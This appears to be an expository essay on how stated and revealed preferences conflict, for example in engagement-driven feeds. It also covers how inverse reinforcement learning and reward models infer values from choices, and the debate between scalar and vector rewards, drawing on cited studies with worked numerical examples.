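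In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item on the feed and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self still wants more with probability q after each item. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but it still gives up W for each one.

The impulsive self cares only about the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one. The reflective self can decide to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

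On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. The expected length of a session is therefore

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its expected benefit to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self knows what to expect, so if the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75, and the company makes its content more moreish without making it any better.

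| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Session length doubles while the benefit falls to zero. If p rises any further, she quits. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until it lost its most engaged user.

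Longer sessions can also mean that she benefits more. If the company instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 6/7, so that she stayed interested for longer, she would again see 7 items per session, but the benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session length which case it is in, even if it wants only to make her happy.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her either, since things that grab people's attention are often enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Her benefit then peaks at 5, when p = 0.5, compared with 4 when nothing is moreish. But sessions are longest, at about 11.5 items, when p = 0.88, and her benefit is then 0 again.

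Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use surveys to find out which case they are in. A company could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, she wanted to see 4 items and saw 7. The company could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

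Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, though they say one could instead describe her as having two inconsistent sets. The model therefore doesn't show that the reflective self is right, and the arithmetic depends on their choice. If the three unwanted items each gave the impulsive self pleasure worth 1.5, and we counted that pleasure, they would add 1.5 to her total benefit instead of taking away 3. Joe's defenders could say that scrolling for longer than is sensible is one of life's small pleasures. I doubt that many people would say this about their own scrolling, but that objection itself relies on what people say.

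### What people say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply, share or linger. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets the algorithm picked for each, and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

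Readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but rated its choices of political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they made readers feel worse about that side. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

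So words and behaviour conflicted much more over politics than over everything else. People may be unable to resist an argument, or they may enjoy angry tweets and not like to admit it. To see what people's answers would produce, the researchers built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. If people had answered to seem fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected those too, so I think most of them were being honest. But the result shows that what people say they want can be one-sided.

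This third feed used only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A company could build such a feed from far more data. In the version published in 2025, Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can keep users coming back. If they're right, a company can act on what users say they want without losing them, though they may spend less time on its platform.

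More recent research suggests that the conflict is partly between different kinds of choice. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked people how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. For each person, they then calculated a correlation between the order of values in the posts and the person's own order, with 1 meaning the two were the same and −1 meaning they were opposite.

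The average correlation with people's stated values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. People's likes and reposts also matched their stated values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and among Democrats the average correlation was slightly negative. X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

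Following an account, liking a post and arguing with a stranger are all choices, but only the first two closely resemble requests for more. Someone who replies to a post to call it disgraceful may have no conflict between her words and her choices. The conflict appears when an algorithm treats her reply as a request for more. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement they recorded, so this explanation is plausible but needs an experiment.

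### Limits people set for themselves

People who really want to spend less time on their phones should be willing to limit their own use. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Some participants could use an app to set daily time limits for Facebook, Instagram and other apps on their phones, starting the next day, but weren't paid to do so. Over about twelve weeks, they spent around 16 percent less time on these apps, or some 22 minutes less a day, than people without the feature. Using a model fitted to the results, the economists estimated that lack of self-control accounts for 31 percent of social media use.

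Setting a limit is better evidence of a self-control problem than a survey answer, because a limit has consequences for the person who sets it. People who set limits behave as if they know a limit would benefit them. In the two-selves model, a limit that let the woman leave as soon as she had had enough would raise her benefit from 1 to 4 when p is 0.75.

But setting a limit is also a choice, made when the person isn't scrolling. It shows that people disagree with themselves and are willing to act on the disagreement. To conclude that the limit is right and the scrolling wrong, we still have to trust the choice people make when planning over the one they make while scrolling. I think this is usually reasonable when people keep their limits for weeks after feeling the effects, because by then they have tried both having a limit and not having one. The 31 percent estimate needs more caution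 because it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

### Written instructions or past choices

People who ask an AI agent to act for them can tell it what they want or let it see what they have chosen before. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look at their own choices while writing. Afterwards, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

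For each participant, the researchers gave one agent only the participant's 13 earlier choices and another only the participant's written instructions. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonuses could depend on either agent's decisions.

| What the agent received | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
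| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is small but statistically reliable. An agent with no information about the person could match 65 percent. Instructions added 6 points to that and choices added 9, which makes the gap look larger. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75 percent, so the AI agent had no advantage over it.

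Two informative past choices were enough to do as well as the written instructions. Two easy choices, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, raised the match only to 68 percent. The informative choices were either between lotteries that are hard to compare or designed to show when people depart from standard theory. In one design, a person first chooses between a certain prize and an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, then between a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 percent chance of the bigger one. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who judges lotteries by their average utility should choose the same prize both times, but many people switch.

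The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that the problem is what people write rather than words as such. The AI's instructions were over six times as long as the human ones and mentioned "expected value" more, whereas people tended to write about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. However, the AI had worked from the person's choices, so the result shows that text can carry the information in those choices, but not that participants had the same information in their heads and couldn't write it down. Someone who believes that people construct their preferences would say that many participants had no general rule to write down.

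The averages also hide large differences between people. The choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, the instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among participants who most often switched in pairs like the one above. When one agent was better and participants had to pick one to act for them, they picked the better one 56 percent of the time, which isn't significantly different from chance.

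An AI agent that has both a person's instructions and a record of her past choices sometimes has to decide which to believe. Ellis and Huang found that when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. They think the companies' training methods may explain the difference. Someone who switches from one model to the other may unknowingly change how much weight her instructions get.

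The experiment leaves out most of the reasons words and choices conflict. Participants wrote their instructions and made both sets of choices in a session that lasted 27 minutes on average, so their circumstances hardly changed. They had little reason to flatter themselves to a machine that might decide their bonus, and choosing a lottery takes little willpower. The remaining conflicts come mostly from error and the difficulty of explaining oneself. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases like a woman who tells her agent to book gym classes and then cancels every one.

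Even for lotteries, the researchers scored both agents by how often they matched people's later choices. Suppose a participant writes that the agent should always take the higher average payment, but gets nervous when choosing and takes the safer lottery both before and after writing this. The agent that saw her choices will predict the safer lottery and score a point, while the agent that followed her instructions won't score, even if she would stand by them on reflection. A test scored against choices can't show that choices are closer than instructions to what people want on reflection. Researchers could better measure that by showing participants the pairs of lotteries on which the two agents disagreed, explaining the odds, and asking which decision they would want an agent to make next time.

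## What a machine can learn about values from behaviour

The AI agents that were given 13 of a person's lottery choices only had to predict the next 13. A machine meant to help someone also has to infer what that person is trying to achieve. If it only copied their behaviour, it would repeat their mistakes and have nothing to copy in any situation where it hadn't observed them choosing.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with a person's observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

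### The noisily rational chooser

To get from behaviour back to reward, the machine needs an assumption about how people get from reward to behaviour. It could assume that they always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Researchers more often assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they take better actions more often. On the Boltzmann rule, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

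P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / [exp(Q(s, a₁)) + exp(Q(s, a₂)) + …],

where the sum runs over everything she could do. This is the logit formula from discrete choice experiments, except that Q also counts the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average Q of the best action in the next situation).

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count.

Suppose the gym gives the woman a reward of 2 tonight but leaves her tired, so the best she can do tomorrow is worth 1. An early night gives her 1.5 tonight and makes tomorrow worth 3. If γ is 0.9, the gym has a Q of 2.9 and the early night a Q of 4.2, so she goes to bed early 79 percent of the time. An observer who ignored tomorrow would conclude that she enjoys bed more than the gym. A machine that knew how tiredness carries over could work out that she may enjoy the gym more and still have good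 reason to skip it.

Companies that train chatbots use the same Boltzmann rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model to score each response. The company assumes that people choose between the two responses by this rule, with the scores in place of Q. It then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

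Many mistakes are systematic, but the rule treats them all as random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for random error has no basis for choosing that explanation over the alternative that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

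### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. They describe a person as a planner applied to a reward function. The planner contains all her reasoning, habits and biases, and it turns a reward function into a policy, which is a description of what she does in every situation. They also suppose that the machine already knows her whole policy, so watching her longer wouldn't help.

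The machine must split the policy back into a planner and a reward function. Many such pairs produce the same policy, including three that are absurd.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she in fact does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
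| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does and always fails |

The second row resembles a crude version of revealed preference, on which even missing her train shows that she wanted to miss it.

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a pair fits, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. That takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy can also build each pair in the table with a few more lines of code. All three are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be, so a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them.

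The true explanation is probably more complicated. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across cultures and sometimes with themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is more complicated, but they don't prove it. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

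Their most worrying result concerns the opposite reward. Take the true planner p and the true reward function R. Now define a new planner, −p, that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then plans as p would. If it receives −R, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

If the woman likes being fit and is fairly good at getting what she likes, her behaviour fits equally well with the theory that she hates being fit and is terrible at avoiding it. The second theory takes only two more minus signs to write down. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so either will do for forecasting, but a machine that acts for her needs to know which is true, because it should book the class under the first theory and cancel it under the second.

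### What a learner has to assume

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the opposite reward, but not the theory that the woman never makes a mistake, so a learner also needs assumptions about which mistakes are likely.

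Looking at how someone reaches a decision could help. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She would make the same move whether she wanted his money or wanted to charm him by letting him win. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she was probably playing to win. If she stayed in because Bob's confidence convinced her that he would beat her, she was probably playing to lose. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which, provided he knew what each step meant.

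Some researchers hope to get assumptions about the planner from resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time and attention. If the woman always books the six o'clock class without reading the timetable, she may be saving effort rather than showing a preference for six o'clock. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the theory could in principle explain many biases as sensible shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved. But they think this would be extremely hard to do in practice, and they object that it treats evolution's goals as roughly the person's own. The objection is a good one where those goals conflict with hers, as when a taste for sugar that helped her ancestors survive gets in the way of her training. It is weaker when the theory is used only to explain small savings of effort, such as not reading the timetable.

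Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They simulated twelve kinds of people who moved around a grid in search of rewarding squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half chose consistently, and the other half were noisy versions of the same planners. Their method relied on the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar situations. It also needed either some tasks where the reward was already known or the assumption that people are close to rational.

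The researchers measured what fraction of the maximum reward a machine would earn for the simulated person by acting on its inferences.

| What the learner did | Share of the maximum, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned the biases, assuming near-rationality | 85–86% |
| Learned the biases, with some rewards known | 90% |

When the learner started with neither known rewards nor a roughly rational planner, its share fell to about 3 percent or less. That is what one would expect if it couldn't tell a reward from its opposite, so the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe is more than a mathematical curiosity.

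These gains came with some loss of accuracy, because a learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality did better than the learned ones, reaching 88 to 99 percent of the maximum. But it reached only 9 percent with a simulated person who planned perfectly and chose noisily. Shah and colleagues recommend combining known biases with flexible learning. They tested only simulated people, and they call it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases across many tasks. The woman, for example, may judge accurately how long a workout takes but badly misjudge how long it takes to leave a party.

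Biases can also help a learner that knows about them to infer what someone prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell which it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers.

### What words add

The woman could say that she overslept. The theorem would still apply, because speech is also behaviour, and some planner fits a person who always says the opposite of what she wants. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say about their aims is modest, and it lets a learner use a great deal of evidence. The assumption will sometimes mislead the learner, since people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

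Machines trained on human writing may also learn many assumptions that people share. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an AI agent predicted most of the lottery choices people made without any information about the people themselves. But predicting what most people would choose is easier than judging which of their choices were mistakes, and a model trained on what people write will learn both the reasons and the excuses they give.

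Words can also tell a learner why someone wants something. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than their behaviour ever shows. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can guess that he wouldn't want one there, because he cares about his health. He argues that most values serve other values in this way, and that a utility function hides the connection because it represents only how much someone values each thing.

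In his formula, a thing's total value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose the woman cares about training only because she wants to finish a race, which is worth 10 to her. She thinks training will raise her chance of finishing from 40 to 70 percent, so it is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. If the organisers cancel the race, training is worth nothing to her. A machine that had stored only the value 3 would keep booking classes, because it would have no record of why she wanted to train.

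De Font-Reaulx says neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that the brain calculates values like this, which is hard to reconcile with Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether the brain has a common currency at all. But the proposal doesn't depend on that idea, because people can give a reason for wanting something without having calculated anything.

### A learner that doesn't know how she slept

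So far the learner has been able to see the situation in which the woman chose, but often it can't. Suppose it sees her choices between evenings but not how she slept the night before. She also has a third option, stretching and then bed, which scores 4 for rest and 1 for fitness. With the weights from the earlier example, her evenings have these values.

| Evening (rest, fitness) | After a short night | After a long night |
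|---|---|---|
| Stretching, then bed (4, 1) | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Early night (4, 0) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gym (0, 3) | 0.9 | 2.1 |

After a long night's sleep, she ranks the gym first, stretching second and an early night last. After a short night's sleep, she ranks stretching first, an early night second and the gym last. Suppose she sleeps long on 55 percent of nights and the learner sees many of her choices between each pair of evenings. The next table gives the share of those choices in which she chooses the evening in each row.

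| Evening | Against stretching | Against the gym | Against an early night | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching, then bed | | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Gym | 0.55 | | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Early night | 0.00 | 0.45 | | 0.45 | 0 |

The last column shows the scores that fit these choices best under the rule that reward models use, with the early night set to 0. The learner ranks her preferences as stretching first, then the gym, then an early night. She doesn't have that ranking on any evening. The learner also predicts that she will choose stretching over the gym 63 percent of the time, but she does so only 45 percent of the time.

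The scores rank the options in the same order as their win totals because, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score.

Suppose that the gym after a long night is worth 10 to her instead of 2.1. The gym's average value is then 5.9, against 2.4 for stretching and 1.9 for an early night. But she already preferred the gym after every long night, so her choices and the learned scores stay the same. The learner still ranks stretching first, although the gym is now best on average.

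### Borda's voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering, which instructions they had or what day of the week it is. With enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, an old voting rule in which a candidate's score depends on how many rivals each voter places below it. The woman after a long night and the woman after a short one are in effect two groups of voters.

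Borda count has well-known faults, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that reward models inherit them. It can reject an option that beats every other head to head. The gym beats stretching in 55 percent of choices and an early night in 55 percent, yet Borda count ranks it second. The result also depends on which options the data include. If nobody had offered the woman an early night, the learner would have compared only the gym and stretching, and put the gym first.

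Voters can also gain by lying. Suppose the two groups are different people, and the 55 percent who prefer the gym falsely claim to prefer an early night to stretching. Stretching's total falls to 0.90 and the early night's rises to 1.00, so the gym wins with 1.10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context does not distort the learned ranking when it acts like ordinary noise, shifting the value of every option independently and by a similar amount. The learned order then matches the order of average values. A bad night's sleep has a different effect, because it makes the gym much worse and an early night better. They also prove that no method of learning from such comparisons can always recover the average values, so a better algorithm would not have recovered the 10.

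In one example, an AI company builds a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, and asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which makes things slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money. Choosing answers by their average value to students would give more weight to the poorer students' strong preference. That isn't always an advantage, since the same method would also give more weight to the strong preferences of fanatics.

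For their main experiment, the researchers used a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In one half, people had picked the more helpful of two responses, and in the other, the less harmful. When a reward model is trained on both halves without a label for which question people were answering, the question is hidden context. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

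| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Identified the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Trained on both | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores, judged cautiously | 13% | 66% |

The last row shows their remedy, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something unseen affects people's answers. The cautious version judges a response by the bottom of its range, so it marks down anything that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. This halved the rate of harmful preferences with almost no loss of helpfulness. The method also detected that the data was a mixture. In one version, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned from one half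 of the data and 77 percent when it learned from the other, but only 53 percent when it learned from both.

This is good evidence about reward models, although the researchers didn't train a chatbot with them. Caution makes sense for jailbreaks because a harmful response is much worse than an unhelpful one. It makes less sense for the woman, who ranks the gym either first or last. A cautious machine would recommend stretching every evening, even when the gym is worth 10 to her. For her, the wide range is more useful as a sign that something is missing from the data. Once the machine also records how she slept, it can learn a separate ranking for each kind of night.

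### What the components are called

Suppose the machine does know how she slept and predicts every choice correctly. It still can't tell from her choices that what she wants is rest and fitness. The value of an evening was the weighted sum w·v. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a way of mixing the old components into new ones that can be undone. Replace the scores v by Av and the weights w by (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

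((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Av) = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w·v,

so every evening keeps its value in every context, and every choice stays the same.

For example, we could make the first component the sum of rest and fitness, called health, and keep fitness as the second but call it exertion. The early night then scores (4, 0), stretching (5, 1) and the gym (3, 3). The new weights are 0.7 and −0.4 after a short night, and 0.3 and 0.4 after a long one. After a short night, the gym is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.9, as before. On this description, she always wants to be healthy, but she dislikes exertion when tired and enjoys it when rested.

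Both descriptions are plausible and give the same results for every evening so far, but they assign different values to a treatment that would give her the fitness of a gym session with no effort. After a short night, the treatment is worth 0.9 under the first description, where it scores 0 for rest and 3 for fitness, and 2.1 under the second, where it scores 3 for health and 0 for exertion. A machine choosing something new to offer her would need the right description.

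Requiring positive weights would rule out the second description but still allow others besides the first. For example, she could have a tired self and a rested self, with only one of them having any weight on a given evening. The gym would score 0.9 for the tired self and 2.1 for the rested self. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish this description from the first, because both give the same values whatever she does. Working out what the weights and scores represent requires other evidence, such as measurements of her sleep and fitness, or her own account of why she stayed at home.

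### Attempts to learn whole value systems

Some researchers deal with this problem by naming the values in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) studied 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen nine times between two routes. They assumed that travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort. Their method first learns scores for how well each route serves each value, and these scores are the same for everyone. It then sorts the travellers into groups and gives each group its own fixed weights for the values.

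The model reproduced 80.7 percent of an average traveller's choices with a single set of weights for everybody, and 84.5 percent with three sets. About 262 travellers fell into a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 into one that cared mostly about time and 38 into one that cared mostly about cost. The gain is modest, and adding groups tends to improve the fit anyway. But the groups make sense, since business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group and 9 percent of the whole sample, although the model hadn't used trip purpose.

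Nearly all the weight in the single set went to comfort, which is odd for people choosing trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 percent of cases where neither route was better on both, the model could score either one as more comfortable. They suggest that the model may have exploited this freedom. If so, its comfort score may partly reflect other factors that helped to explain people's choices.

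The data also include only one trip purpose for each person, so the study can suggest that business travellers care more about time than shoppers do, but it can't show whether the same person cares more about time on a business trip than on a shopping trip.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequences of actions. The learner first receives ratings of how much more one sequence promotes a value than another does, which gives each component its meaning. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that explain a particular person's behaviour. In a simulation of firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving people at all costs, the learner recovered the weights to within about 0.002.

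It did less well with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, who weighed fuel, comfort and time. One driver's true weights were 0 for fuel, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for time, and the learner estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still led to almost the same routes, because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel. The error would matter if the driver moved to a city where the faster roads used more fuel. So even when outsiders have named the components, a learner can find their weights only from choices in which the components conflict.

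The simulated people also chose by the kind of rule the learner assumed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the relevant values, that everyone understands them in much the same way, and that people choose rationally by a weighted sum of those values. In their model, a person's weights stay the same across situations, though how well an action serves each value can vary.

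*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this structure and assigns each person to one group with one value system, so the woman would have to belong to the same group on Monday and Thursday. A researcher could get around this by treating each of her evenings as a separate person and letting the method sort the evenings into groups. If the groups matched how she had slept, and sleep then predicted the right group for evenings the method hadn't seen, the method would have identified a context that wasn't among its inputs.

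## What objective to give a machine that serves people with changing wants

Suppose the woman has a machine that books her gym classes, answers her invitations and controls the heating in her bedroom. It has learned how her choices vary with her sleep and with how often she has seen her friends. Its designer still has to decide what the machine should try to achieve. It could maximise a single score, keep several scores separate, consult her when it can't tell which evening is better, or follow rules about how a good assistant behaves.

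Most researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, give the machine a single score to maximise. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 percent maximised utility in some form. Only 9 percent started from principles, and 91 percent didn't say whose values they meant.

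Some of these figures follow from how the researchers picked the papers. They started with four influential papers, mostly about training AI systems on human feedback, and looked at work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Those training methods maximise a score learned from preferences, so, as expected, most of the sample did too. The lack of definitions is more informative, because researchers using these methods could still have said what values are. The researchers also classed 53 percent of the papers as treating values as static, but two people reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time, so this figure deserves little weight.

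### One utility function with context as an input

A single function can rank sleep first on Monday and exercise first on Thursday if it takes the evening and the circumstances as inputs. The designer could give the machine such a function and tell it to maximize the total score. The machine would then always have a ranking, even for evenings it had never seen.

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They said a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also preferred it because it is general, and a method that can maximise any reward will handle the special cases too.

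In reinforcement learning, though, the reward arrives one step at a time, and each step's reward can depend only on the situation as the machine describes it. Suppose the woman wants one evening with friends and one at home this week, in either order, and the machine's description includes only the day. Let c₁ and h₁ be the rewards for company and home on Monday, and c₂ and h₂ the rewards on Thursday. Company followed by home has to beat company twice, so

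c₁ + h₂ > c₁ + c₂, which means h₂ > c₂.

Home followed by company has to beat home twice, so

h₁ + c₂ > h₁ + h₂, which means c₂ > h₂.

No rewards can satisfy both conditions. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are simple tasks that no reward of this kind can express. The woman's problem disappears if the description also records what she did on Monday. The machine can then get a reward of 1 on Thursday for whichever kind of evening she hasn't had yet.

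Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out general conditions in 2023. A person's preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, including completeness, and one further condition about time. Placing the same event before two possible futures may change the size of the gap in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on the event and not on the futures. For example, a dinner tonight may make tomorrow matter less, but it mustn't reverse the order of tomorrow's options. The woman breaks this condition if the machine records each evening only as "dinner" or "home", because after two dinners she would rather stay in. Her reversal no longer breaks it if the machine also records how many dinners came before.

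The main weakness of this design is that nobody knows in advance everything the description should include. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of keeping a promise, which depends on something that may have happened months ago. A designer could avoid the problem by scoring each whole history instead of adding up rewards, but then almost anything fits, including a function that gives 1 to whatever the woman did and 0 to everything else. Many functions of whole histories would also take far too long to maximise.

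A defender can reply that designers should start with a short description and add circumstances when the machine goes wrong. This works best when the machine has a narrow job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is often suitable for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Choosing between two yoga classes on Thursday is a similar task, but deciding whether the woman should move to another city isn't. A complete function would give an answer about the move even if she had none.

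### A vector of rewards

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues, in reply to Silver and his co-authors, that a machine should receive a separate reward for each objective. Part of the argument is about what happens when a designer combines objectives with fixed weights. Suppose the machine can arrange the woman's week in three ways, and w is the weight on company, from 0 to 1.

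| Weekly plan (company, quiet) | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Out all week (4, 0) | 4w | 0 |
| In all week (0, 4) | 4(1 − w) | 0 |
| Some of each (1.8, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Going out all week scores at least 2 if w is at least a half, and staying in all week scores more than 2 if w is less than a half. So the balanced plan never scores highest, whatever the weights, although neither of the other plans is at least as good on both counts. A machine that maximised the lower of a plan's two scores would choose the balanced plan.

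The example counts against fixed linear weights, but not against every function that gives each plan a single number. Taking the lower of the two scores would work, and so would adding their square roots, which gives 2, 2 and about 2.7. A machine that receives one reward at a time could use either rule if it kept running totals for company and quiet and received its reward at the end of the week.

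Whichever rule the designer picks, he also has to decide how long a period it covers. If the woman goes out all one week and stays in all the next, she averages 2 for company and 2 for quiet, beating the balanced plan on both. But in each of those weeks, one of her two scores is 0. The machine should alternate if she cares about the long run, and balance each week if a week without friends is miserable even when she saw plenty of them the week before.

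Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent some strict priorities, such as putting sleep first and using company only to break ties. This is true when the quantities vary continuously, but a single number works if the machine counts sleep in whole minutes and scores company from 0 to 10. It can multiply the minutes by 11 and add the company score, so that one more minute of sleep always outweighs any amount of company.

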